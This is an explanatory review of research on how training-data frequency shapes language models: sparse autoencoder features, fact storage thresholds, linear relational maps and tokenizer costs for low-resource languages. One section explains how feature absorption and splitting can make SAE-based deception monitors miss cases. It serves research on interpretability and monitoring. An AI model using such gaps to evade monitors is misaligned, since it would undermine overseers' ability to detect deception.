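A common feature can also use up directions that might otherwise go to rarer ones. Some features have more than one dimension and trace out a shape called a feature manifold, such as a circle for the days of the week. An SAE can reconstruct the points on a circle with a few directions, but it can lower its loss slightly by using more, each active on a shorter arc. In an experiment by Michaud and colleagues, a single circle could take up dozens of directions before the loss leveled off. If the feature is common enough, each extra direction can lower the loss more than a first direction for a rare concept would.

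Whether this matters in large dictionaries depends on two exponents. Suppose that feature frequency falls with rank as r to the power −(1 + a), and that the loss on each feature falls with its number of directions as n to the power −b. If b is larger than a, the number of features in the dictionary grows in proportion to its size. If b is smaller, common features absorb a growing share of the directions, and the number of features grows only as

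N^((1 + b)/(1 + a))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the number of features captured grows as the number of directions to the power 0.7, so ten times as many directions capture only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single manifold took up so many directions that a sparse autoencoder with 100 million of them captured only 3 million features.

The Sonnet result does not rule this out. The same formulas imply that the threshold frequency falls as N to the power −(1 + a) if extra directions go to new features, and as N to the power −(1 + b) if common manifolds absorb most of them. We would expect a threshold close to 1/N if a is near zero and nothing is absorbed, but also if a is much larger, b is near zero and absorption is severe.

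Michaud and colleagues do not know the exponents for real models and leave the question open. Their best argument against severe absorption comes from manifolds where a feature varies in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic. On these, the loss stopped improving after about two directions per dimension. Absorption should also crowd directions together, but in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found that few directions had a near-duplicate.

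One-dimensional features can also take up several directions. In feature splitting, one direction in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. The smallest dictionary for Sonnet had one San Francisco feature, which split into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues also found features for new subjects in the larger dictionaries, such as a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

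Splitting is compatible with the idea that SAEs learn features in order of frequency, because a specific aspect of San Francisco, such as its restaurants, may come up more often than a small country does. But all three dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so the number of San Francisco directions can't measure how much capacity Sonnet gives the city.

Feature absorption is a different problem, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a dog, which is an animal. Whenever "golden retriever" is active, "dog" is too. Suppose the model represents the two as perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE that uses a separate direction for each has a total activity of 2 on a golden retriever. An SAE that uses one direction pointing between them can rebuild the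 same activations with a total activity of about 1.41, which lowers the usual sparsity penalty.

The "dog" direction then stays inactive on golden retrievers, even though it still looks like a dog feature on most other text. Estimating the frequency of "dog" from this direction would give too low a number. Absorption is another reason the activity of SAE directions is an unreliable guide to the frequencies of the underlying features.

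### Rare directions vary between training runs

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model and data can learn different directions if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 directions on a layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, and found that runs shared only 30% of their directions.

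Rare features are less reproducible than common ones. Song and colleagues trained several SAEs on Pythia-160M and paired the directions from different runs. For the TopK design, the table gives the average cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means the directions are identical.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of features | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
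| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

One likely reason is that an SAE is trained on few examples of a rare feature. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructs activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but that its features are less reproducible. A feature active once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the smaller set and 500 times in the larger one. Reconstruction can be accurate with either set because rare features contribute little to the average error.

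A feature that disappears in another run may still reflect real structure in the network's activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same region differently each time.

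Many of the unstable features also had little to do with concepts. The automatic explanations for 39% of them mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features from the reconstructed activations worsened GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to account for the difference in frequency.

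Whether a rare concept near the threshold in Sonnet has its own direction may therefore depend partly on chance. Another training run might produce directions for a somewhat different 60% of the London boroughs.

### Changing the SAE's data while keeping the model

Researchers can test how an SAE's training data affects its features by changing the data while keeping the model fixed. Anthropic tried this with Sonnet after finding that even the largest dictionary had few directions for a narrow safety-relevant topic. It added generated text on the topic to the SAE's training data and got more detailed features, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2024). Sonnet had not changed, so it could already distinguish these finer concepts. Anthropic describes the result as preliminary and does not report how many features the SAE gained.

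Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran a more controlled comparison on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 directions, on 400 million tokens each, one on general text and the other on conversations with chatbots. They then tested how well each SAE could reconstruct a direction they already knew was in the model, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. A single direction from the conversation SAE approximated this direction better than a combination of 32 directions from the general one.

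They also trained SAEs on the base version of the model, which had not been through chat training. The SAE trained on the base model with conversations did better than the one trained on the chat model with general text, so the SAE's data mattered more here than the difference between the two models. However, the experiment covers one direction in one small model, with a single SAE for each combination. The two models also share most of their training, so the comparison provides little evidence about a concept that one model saw a thousand times as often as the other.

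In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested many rare terms at once. They started with two copies of an SAE for Gemma 2B that had 16,384 directions. They continued training one copy on a general web collection and the other on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text retrieved from that collection. They counted a token from physics papers as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one SAE direction promoted most strongly. The SAE trained further on physics text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, although both SAEs had the same number of directions.

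Muhamed and colleagues also changed the SAE's loss to give much more weight to the examples with the largest errors, which often involve rare concepts, instead of minimizing the average error. The SAE then covered common and rare concepts more evenly, but its individual directions matched concepts somewhat less precisely. Changing either the SAE's data or its loss can therefore move the threshold while the model stays fixed.

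These results are strong evidence that many rare concepts lack a direction because of the SAE, but they do not show that a model devotes as much capacity to rare concepts as to common ones. A specialized SAE may find a weak or heavily overlapping feature because its training data contains many more examples of it.

### An experiment that could separate the two

To measure the model's contribution, researchers would have to do the converse, keeping the SAE's data fixed and changing how often the model itself saw each concept. A simple version could use two sets of invented animals, with matching descriptions so that neither set is harder to learn:

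1. Train two models from scratch on almost identical text. In model A's data, each animal from set 1 appears 10,000 times and each animal from set 2 appears 100 times. In model B's data, the counts are reversed.
2. Run new text through both models, with all the animals appearing equally often.
3. Train several SAEs on each model's activations, using the same text and settings but different random starting weights.
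4. Compare how often the two sets of animals get directions.

If only the SAE's data matters, animals from both sets should get directions equally often in both models. If a model's capacity follows frequency in its own training data, more animals from set 1 should get directions in model A, and more from set 2 in model B. The animals would have to appear in the SAE's data at close to the threshold frequency, because almost all of them would get a direction in either model if they were much more common, and almost none would if they were much rarer.

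Using more than two frequencies would give a curve like the one for Sonnet, but without the SAE's contribution. It would also help to measure the strength of each animal's representation directly, by comparing activations on sentences that differ only in the animal they name. An SAE might miss an animal because the model represents it weakly or because its direction overlaps with others, and these two causes have different implications for capacity.

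An untrained model would be a useful control. Gerasimov and colleagues note that earlier researchers got plausible-looking explanations even from SAEs trained on models with random weights. Such a model still turns each token into a distinct list of numbers, so an SAE could find a direction for "helium" that reflects the word rather than anything learned about the gas. This control is especially relevant to the Sonnet study because all of its concepts had one-word names.

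### Searching a dictionary for a rare but important concept

Some researchers hope to use SAE directions to detect rare but important things in a model, such as signs of deception. But a missing direction is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The London boroughs are a harmless example, but an SAE could also lack a direction for a dangerous subject that appears once in a hundred million tokens.

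The threshold gives a rough idea of how much extra data might help. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens and the dictionary has 12 million alive features. If the S-curve depends mainly on the SAE's data, the concept would have to appear about 80 times per billion tokens of that data to have an even chance of getting a direction. That many mentions would be easy to add, but only for concepts someone has thought of in advance, and the mentions should be as varied as the situations the detector has to work in.

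Even when a concept has a direction, that direction may not detect it reliably. Because of absorption, a general deception direction could stay inactive on the specific kind of deception that matters most, just as the "dog" direction does on golden retrievers. Splitting can spread a concept over many directions, so that a monitor that uses only one of them misses most cases. A feature in one dictionary may also have no counterpart in another. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that only 7 of 22 safety-relevant features from the smallest Sonnet dictionary had a related feature in the largest.

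A convincing label is not enough to show that a direction represents a concept. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts fixed at, or close to, random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of how interpretable their directions were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A larger dictionary also makes a coincidental match more likely. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, even untrained SAEs appeared to match more concepts as their dictionaries grew. A direction used to detect a concept therefore needs to be tested on examples that were not used to choose it.

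If such examples are available, training a linear probe on them may be better. The probe learns a direction for one chosen concept, which doesn't have to compete with millions of others for a place in a dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compares the two methods on detecting whether a model recognizes that a question is answerable. Probes did better than SAE features on the kind of questions the probes had been trained on, and SAE features generalized inconsistently to other kinds.

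Templeton and colleagues built some probes from only a few examples, but they could not interpret the resulting directions, and changing the model's activations along them usually did not have the intended effect. A dictionary can also turn up concepts nobody expected, which a probe cannot do because its designers must already have the concept in mind. But the rarer such a concept is in the SAE's data, the less likely the dictionary is to contain it.

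## How often a fact must appear before a model stores it and represents it linearly

A model stores a fact if it can produce it, for example by completing "The capital of Tuvalu is" with "Funafuti". It represents the fact linearly if the same linear map that takes its representations of other countries to those of their capitals also takes its representation of Tuvalu to that of Funafuti. A model can store a fact without representing it linearly, so the two may have different frequency thresholds. Storage is easier to study, because researchers can invent facts, choose how often each appears in the training data and check which the model has learned.

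### Bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measures storage in bits, using generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person has a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Recording which of 300 universities someone attended takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A whole biography takes about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. A model can't predict random values better than chance unless it has stored them, so its loss on the words that give those values shows how many bits it has stored.

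When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. With 100 appearances per fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about roughly 3.8 million of these people at 1,000 appearances, and 1.9 million at 100. The 2-bit figure also held for other transformer designs and when the parameters were rounded to 8 bits each, but not when they were rounded to 4.

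These counts include every mention of a fact, however it is worded. The models stored slightly more when nearly every mention used new wording than when they trained on the same text 1,000 times.

Cutting the frequency to a tenth only halved the storage, which is far from proportional. But because everyone in a given training run appeared equally often, the result shows how much a model stores when all its facts are rarer, not how it divides its capacity between common and rare facts.

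### When other text competes

Web text contains much that is useless to a model, such as product serial numbers. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with "junk" biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. With each useful fact still appearing 100 times, the model stored only about a twentieth as much useful information as it did without the junk. Increasing the appearances to 300 raised this to a third of the amount stored with 100 appearances and no junk, and increasing them to 1,000 raised it to about three-quarters.

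They then replaced the junk with biographies of just 1,000 people, repeated many times. This time the model stored as much of the useful facts as it did without any other text. The useful facts appeared the same number of times and made up the same share of the tokens in both experiments, so neither number is enough to predict what a model stores without considering what else is in the data.

The source of a mention may matter too. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model trained on useful biographies mixed with junk stored a twentieth of what it stored without the junk. When they put a special token in front of every useful biography, much as if each Wikipedia paragraph began with the site's name, the model stored half of that junk-free amount.

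Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar invented biographies with real web text and found abrupt changes in what models learned. In one experiment, they held the biographies' share of the tokens fixed and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Small models recalled almost none of the 320,000 people. Above a critical size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when the biographies made up a larger share of the data.

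Changing the biographies' share of the tokens while keeping the model the same size had a similar effect. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people when their biographies made up 30% of the tokens, but it answered 80% of questions correctly when that share was 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 512 billion tokens, 20% of which came from biographies of 320,000 people. Each person appeared about 3,000 times, yet the model recalled almost nothing. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, by contrast, 1,000 appearances were enough to fill a model to its limit when the training data contained nothing else.

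### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating capacity as a limited resource that is allocated where it lowers the loss most. They compare it to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the items worth most for their size.

Suppose that a model has room for M bits and that training has found the best use for them. A bit spent on a fact that comes up in a fraction f of predictions lowers the average loss by f bits, and each further bit does the same until the fact is complete. Bits spent on web text have diminishing returns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A × M^(−α), where A and α are constants, one more bit lowers it by αA × M^(−α−1). When the invented facts make up a small part of the data, storing one is therefore worthwhile only if

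f > αA / M^(α+1)

The equal-marginal-value rule applies here too, but each unit of capacity spent on a fact brings the same return until the model has stored the whole fact. Facts with the same frequency therefore become worth storing at the same point.

For example, suppose that spending one more bit of capacity on web text lowers the average loss by 3 billionths of a bit, and that each invented fact comes up in 2 of every billion predictions. Each bit then lowers the loss more when spent on web text, so the best model stores none of the facts. With α = 0.283, the value Gu and colleagues measured for their web text, one more bit spent on web text would lower the loss of a model twice as large by only about 1.2 billionths of a bit, so all of the facts would be worth storing. Training for longer doesn't change these numbers, which would explain why 3,000 appearances had so little effect.

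The argument also implies that the threshold frequency should fall as models grow, in proportion to model size to the power −1.283. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies in 100 groups, some much more common than others. They took the threshold to be the frequency of the most common group on which accuracy fell below 80%, and measured an exponent of −1.152. In theory, a model ten times as large should store facts that are 19 times rarer, while the measured exponent implies 14 times rarer.

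The experiments on real facts used PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, with monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. The threshold again fell roughly as a power of model size in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, although the exponent differed between families.

If the argument is right, a model stores a fact once its frequency in the training data passes a threshold, and further repetition doesn't increase the capacity the fact uses. A birth date mentioned a million times would take up no more room than one mentioned 10,000 times, as long as both are above the threshold.

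A model can therefore learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. Gu and colleagues took a training mixture from which a 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. They deleted some of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, so that biographies made up the same share of the tokens.

| People kept | Frequency of each remaining person | Accuracy |
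|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1× | near 0% |
| 62.5% | 1.6× | near 0% |
| 56.25% | 1.8× | 39.8% |
| 50% | 2× | 37.5% |
| 25% | 4× | 23.5% |

The threshold in this case is between 1.6 and 1.8 times the original frequency. Once the remaining people appear more often than that, keeping fewer of them only reduces the number of facts to learn.

Slow learning is a likelier explanation for the junk experiment than the knapsack argument, since the damage shrank as training went on. Each junk person was also far rarer than each useful one, so the best model would have used no capacity on the junk. A fact can therefore be missing because the model's capacity is better used for other facts, or because training stopped too early.

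It is also unclear how sharp the threshold is in ordinary training. In most of these experiments, the biographies made up at least 10% of the tokens, while Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of the training data for OLMo 2, an open language model. The biographies also shared a format and, except in the test with 100 groups, appeared equally often. Facts in real text vary in frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues expect them to have different thresholds. Average accuracy would then rise gradually, as in the quantization model, even if each fact had a sharp threshold.

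### Rare entities in recent models

Two 2023 studies cited by Smith and colleagues linked frequency to recall in real models. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that contained the relevant entity. Mallen and colleagues, who created PopQA, found that models were reliable only on popular entities. Models have since become much larger and now recall much rarer facts, but they still recall facts about common entities better than facts about rare ones.

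In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the harder questions ask when a little-known institution was founded or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. GPT-5.5 answered 83% correctly overall and 67% in the second most obscure tier. In the most obscure tier, the best models scored about 22% to 28% and the median model about 8%, and Li suspects that some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

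Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, so the drop in accuracy from one tier to the next partly results from how the tiers were defined. The comparison between models is more informative. Among models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Methods that improved reasoning in small models have apparently not enabled them to store many more facts, as one would expect if each fact needs a certain number of bits.

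Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models, where only some of the parameters process each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models with 32 experts per layer used about 9% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter. However, some recent models decline to answer when unsure, which lowers their score even if they have stored the fact.

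Smith and colleagues found that a single model's scores varied widely by topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 when asked for references on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

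In their fitted curve, performance depends on 1.48 times the logarithm of the number of parameters plus 0.46 times the logarithm of the number of works on the topic. A model ten times as large should therefore do as well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as much literature. This factor is much larger than the 14 that Gu and colleagues measured, possibly because a new paper usually adds new facts to a topic instead of repeating old ones. The two figures would agree if a topic with 1,600 times as much literature repeated each of its facts only about 14 times as often.

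*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of longer answers about popular and rare entities. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. For smaller Llama and Qwen models, the scores for popular and rare entities differed by about a factor of two.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) measures an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a public database. For GPT-5.4, recall (the share of known facts that the model produced) rose from 0.34 for the least popular entities to 0.47 for the most popular, while precision (the share of its statements that were correct) fell from 0.69 to 0.62. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose with popularity. A model's output can therefore be more complete but less reliable for popular entities, and a single accuracy score could hide this.

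Popularity is only a proxy for frequency in the training data, so Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained small models on English Wikipedia and labeled mentions of entities throughout the text, including indirect ones such as "the team". Their models, with up to a billion parameters, reached 7% accuracy on PopQA overall but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. OLMo-2-1B, which trained on far more text, scored 14% overall and 74% on those questions. Most of its advantage came from rare facts.

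Gottesman and colleagues also saved thousands of copies of the models during training. The models both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. They learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, so two facts mentioned equally often may not be equally easy to learn.

### One map for a whole relation

A correct answer reveals little about the form in which a model stores a fact. Merullo and colleagues studied that form with linear relational embeddings, using a method that Hernandez and colleagues had developed for language models. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", it works as follows:

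1. Take eight subjects, such as Miles Davis, and give the model prompts that ask for each one's instrument.
2. For each subject, record s, the activations at the subject's name in a middle layer, and o, the final activations from which the model produces its answer.
3. Measure how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. This gives a matrix for each subject, and the average of the eight matrices is W.
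4. Average what is left over, o − Ws, to get a constant b.
5. For any other subject, predict o ≈ βWs + b, where β is a scaling factor chosen for the relation.

Many nonlinear layers lie between s and o, so this isn't guaranteed to work for other musicians. Merullo and colleagues measured how well it works with two scores, faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map's answer matches the model's. It can be misleadingly high when a model gives the same answer to almost everything, as models often do early in training, so the researchers relied mostly on causality.

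Causality is measured by running the map backward. Suppose that the model says Miles Davis plays the trumpet and the researchers want it to say "guitar". If o′ is the final activation for "guitar", the required change in s is

Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. They add Δs to the activations for Miles Davis and let the remaining layers run as usual. Causality is the share of such edits that change the answer as intended. A high score means that the map captures something the model uses, and not just a pattern that someone can read from its activations.

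Merullo and colleagues fitted maps for 24 factual relations, including countries and their largest cities, companies and their headquarters, and people and their mothers. They repeated this for two OLMo models at eight points in training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and counted how often each subject and object had appeared together by each point. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. How often "France" and "Paris" appear together seems to matter more than how common either is.

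Relations had an average causality above 0.9 if they passed a threshold number of co-occurrences, which was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The smallest model had the highest threshold, but three models are too few to establish that size is the reason.

The threshold was the same at every stage of training. A relation that reaches 1,000 co-occurrences within the first 41 billion tokens is about 50 times as common as one that needs all 2 trillion, yet both tended to have a good linear map once they reached that count. The total count therefore seems to matter more for linear structure than the relation's share of the data. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a high total count did not make up for too small a share.

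These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they do not apply to single facts. For example, a relation with ten pairs averages 1,000 co-occurrences if one pair has 9,910 and the other nine have 10 each. We therefore can't infer from the thresholds whether a pair that appears 1,000 times has a linear representation.

### Star constellations

Accuracy and causality usually rose together. In the final version of OLMo-7B, they differed by no more than 11 percentage points on average. The most striking exception was the relation between stars and their constellations. After seeing five examples, the model named the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data.

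Storage may need far fewer mentions than linear structure does. A model might learn each star's constellation separately, without a rule that works for all of them. The relation between products and the companies that make them, which also has few co-occurrences, showed the same pattern. But linear structure can also come first. At one point in training, causality for foods and their countries of origin was 65% while accuracy was 42%, so a model can have a usable linear map before it reliably gives the right answers.

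The models may instead be inferring each star's constellation from its name. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, studied the same relation in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. One of the stars is called "rho01 Cnc", and Cnc is the standard abbreviation for Cancer. A model that has learned the abbreviations can answer correctly without having stored anything about that star. A search for the star's name next to the word "Cancer" would also miss most of the relevant training data.

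Rohweder and colleagues found that the model associated "rho01 Cnc" most strongly with "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing". It had apparently confused the star with computer-controlled machine tools. This could explain a poor linear map, since the map starts from the representation of the subject. It also makes the 84% figure weaker evidence that a model can store facts after 21 mentions.

A low causality score does not rule out other kinds of linear structure either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a different probe, trained on many more examples of each relation, to read attributes from a model's representation of a subject. It finds much more linear structure than the earlier method did. The probe scored 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, on a scale where always ranking the correct answer first would score 1 and always ranking it second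 would score 0.5. Rohweder and colleagues note in summarizing *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) that the results also depend on the layer and on how the prompt phrases the relation.

### Estimating frequencies in another model's data

If linear structure depends on frequency, measurements of a model might reveal what was in its training data. Merullo and colleagues tried this by training a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a term occurred. Its inputs were the causality and faithfulness scores, the model's accuracy, and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. They tested the forest on relations it had not seen and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count.

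Within OLMo-7B, the estimates for objects such as "The Beatles" were correct about 70% of the time. The method was then fitted on one model and applied to another with different training data. The table compares the results with those from a version that used only accuracy and probabilities, and with those from always guessing the average frequency.

| Quantity estimated | Fitted on | Tested on | With linear scores | Without them | Average guess |
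|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object frequency | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object frequency | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Co-occurrences | OLMo-7B | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Co-occurrences | GPT-J | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The linear scores clearly help estimate object frequency in GPT-J. In the last row they add almost nothing, because most co-occurrence counts are close to the average and guessing the average already does well. It is odd that the method estimates object frequency better than it estimates co-occurrence, since co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality.

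Some estimates were close. From the fact that Menangle Park is in Australia, the method estimated that "Australia" occurred 3.0 million times in GPT-J's data, and the true count was 3.6 million. But it estimated 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, which appeared 2,817 times. The true count for Princess Diana was 27,094, and the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's, a 44-fold difference.

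A factor of ten in either direction is also a generous margin. For a term that occurs 10,000 times, any estimate from 1,000 to 100,000 would count as correct. That may be enough to tell whether a secret corpus covers a subject at all, but not to rank similar concepts by frequency.

### Correlation and cause

A correlation of 0.82 is high, but 24 relations are a small sample. If the relations were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.92, but they are not fully independent because several concern the same countries or people. We should therefore be cautious about the finding that co-occurrence matters more than subject or object frequency.

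Rohweder and colleagues obtained weaker correlations for OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness correlated at 0.57 with object frequency, 0.46 with co-occurrence and only 0.14 with subject frequency, so co-occurrence was no longer the best predictor. Their study isn't a direct replication, because they used faithfulness instead of causality, correlated ranks instead of values and chose a somewhat different set of relations. They also counted by whole document, so two names could count as co-occurring even when they appeared far apart.

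They propose that linearity depends on how salient the answer is for the subject. To measure salience, they estimated the model's likely continuations of a prompt that names no relation, such as "France is known for", and checked how high its answer to the real question ranked among them. Salience had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. Countries are closely associated with their capitals, and the linear map for capitals agreed with the model 88% of the time. Few people are known for who their father is, and the map for fathers agreed only 7% of the time.

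Another of their experiments suggests that much of the map is not specific to the relation. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and the linear embedding for capitals gave the correct capital for 12. When they replaced its βWs term with the one for largest cities but kept the constant b for capitals, it still gave the correct capital for 12. In this case the constant seems to select the relation, while the map brings out what the model associates with the country.

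Salience and frequency overlap as explanations, since Paris is probably salient for France partly because the two appear together so often. But relations also differ in how many possible answers they have, which has little to do with frequency. Almost every person has a different father, whereas many athletes share a sport, and a map can succeed more easily when there are only a few possible answers. Comparing fathers with sports therefore changes frequency, salience and the number of possible answers all at once.

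Comparing facts within one relation avoids some of these problems. The linear embedding for capitals gave the right answer for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 countries that Rohweder and colleagues added, which appear less often in text. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, it produced "Paris". The model itself gave the correct capital for all 22. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that a model can store a fact about a rarely mentioned country without representing it in the same linear form as facts about common ones.

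Measurements during training also make it less likely that the correlation just reflects the model's general ability, because relations had good linear maps at the same average count early and late in training. But the evidence for linear structure is still correlational, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linear representations. To show that, they would have had to retrain models with different frequencies, which they considered too expensive. Gu and colleagues did set the frequencies themselves, so their evidence that frequency affects storage is causal.

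## Languages with little training text

A whole language can be rare in training data, along with all its words and grammar, just as a single fact can be rare because few people write about it. Languages share a limited number of entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary and parameters in the rest of the network. Developers deliberately allocate vocabulary entries by frequency, so the vocabulary is the one part of a model whose allocation rule we know exactly.

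### How counting pairs builds a vocabulary

The usual method is byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Suppose the sample contains "sun" 10 times, "run" 5 times, and two Swahili words, "jua" (sun) 3 times and "juu" (up) once. The first five merges are:

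| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + n | 15 | un |
| 2 | s + un | 10 | sun |
| 3 | r + un | 5 | run |
| 4 | j + u | 4 | ju |
| 5 | ju + a | 3 | jua |

If the vocabulary has room for only three merges, all three go to English, although 4 of the 19 words are Swahili. "Sun" is then one token and "jua" is three. Two more merges would make "jua" a single token. Vocabulary entries therefore follow the threshold version of the claim, and the cutoff falls as the vocabulary grows.

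Every token in the vocabulary takes up the same number of parameters, however rare it is. The model stores an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers whose length equals the model's width. In a model with a width of 4,096, each token takes up 4,096 parameters, or twice as many if the language-model head has its own matrix.

Embeddings can make up most of a small multilingual model's parameters. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained a model called XLM-R on 100 languages. Its smaller version has a vocabulary of 250,000 entries, each with an embedding 768 numbers long, so the embeddings take up 192 million of its 270 million parameters. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, calculated that giving each of 252 languages its own vocabulary of 32,000 entries would need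 about a billion parameters, even with embeddings only 128 numbers long.

### Tokens needed for the same text

A language with few entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary needs more tokens for the same content. Its token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in the English version. In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found a premium of up to 15 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with tokenizers such as GPT-4's (cited in Kim and Jung, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, 2026).

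Newer tokenizers have helped some languages much more than others. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The premium for Bengali was 6.9 with a 2023 tokenizer and 1.7 with o200k, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and uses for GPT-5. For Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, the premium fell only from 10.0 to 6.8.

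The choice of tokenizer can matter as much as its age. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured a premium of 7.4 for Amharic with o200k and 2.5 with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. For Bambara in the N'Ko script, the premium was close to 9 with both. Some newer tokenizers are also less compact than their predecessors. According to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use roughly 30% more tokens than earlier Claude models for the same text.

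Somide counted tokens per word, which can mislead because languages put different amounts of information into a word. For example, one Inuktitut word means "They wanted to catch a walrus" (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*). For Yoruba with o200k, the premium is 1.85 per word in Somide's data but 3.1 for the whole text in Câmara's. The texts differ, but part of the gap may arise because Yoruba needs more words than English to say the same thing.

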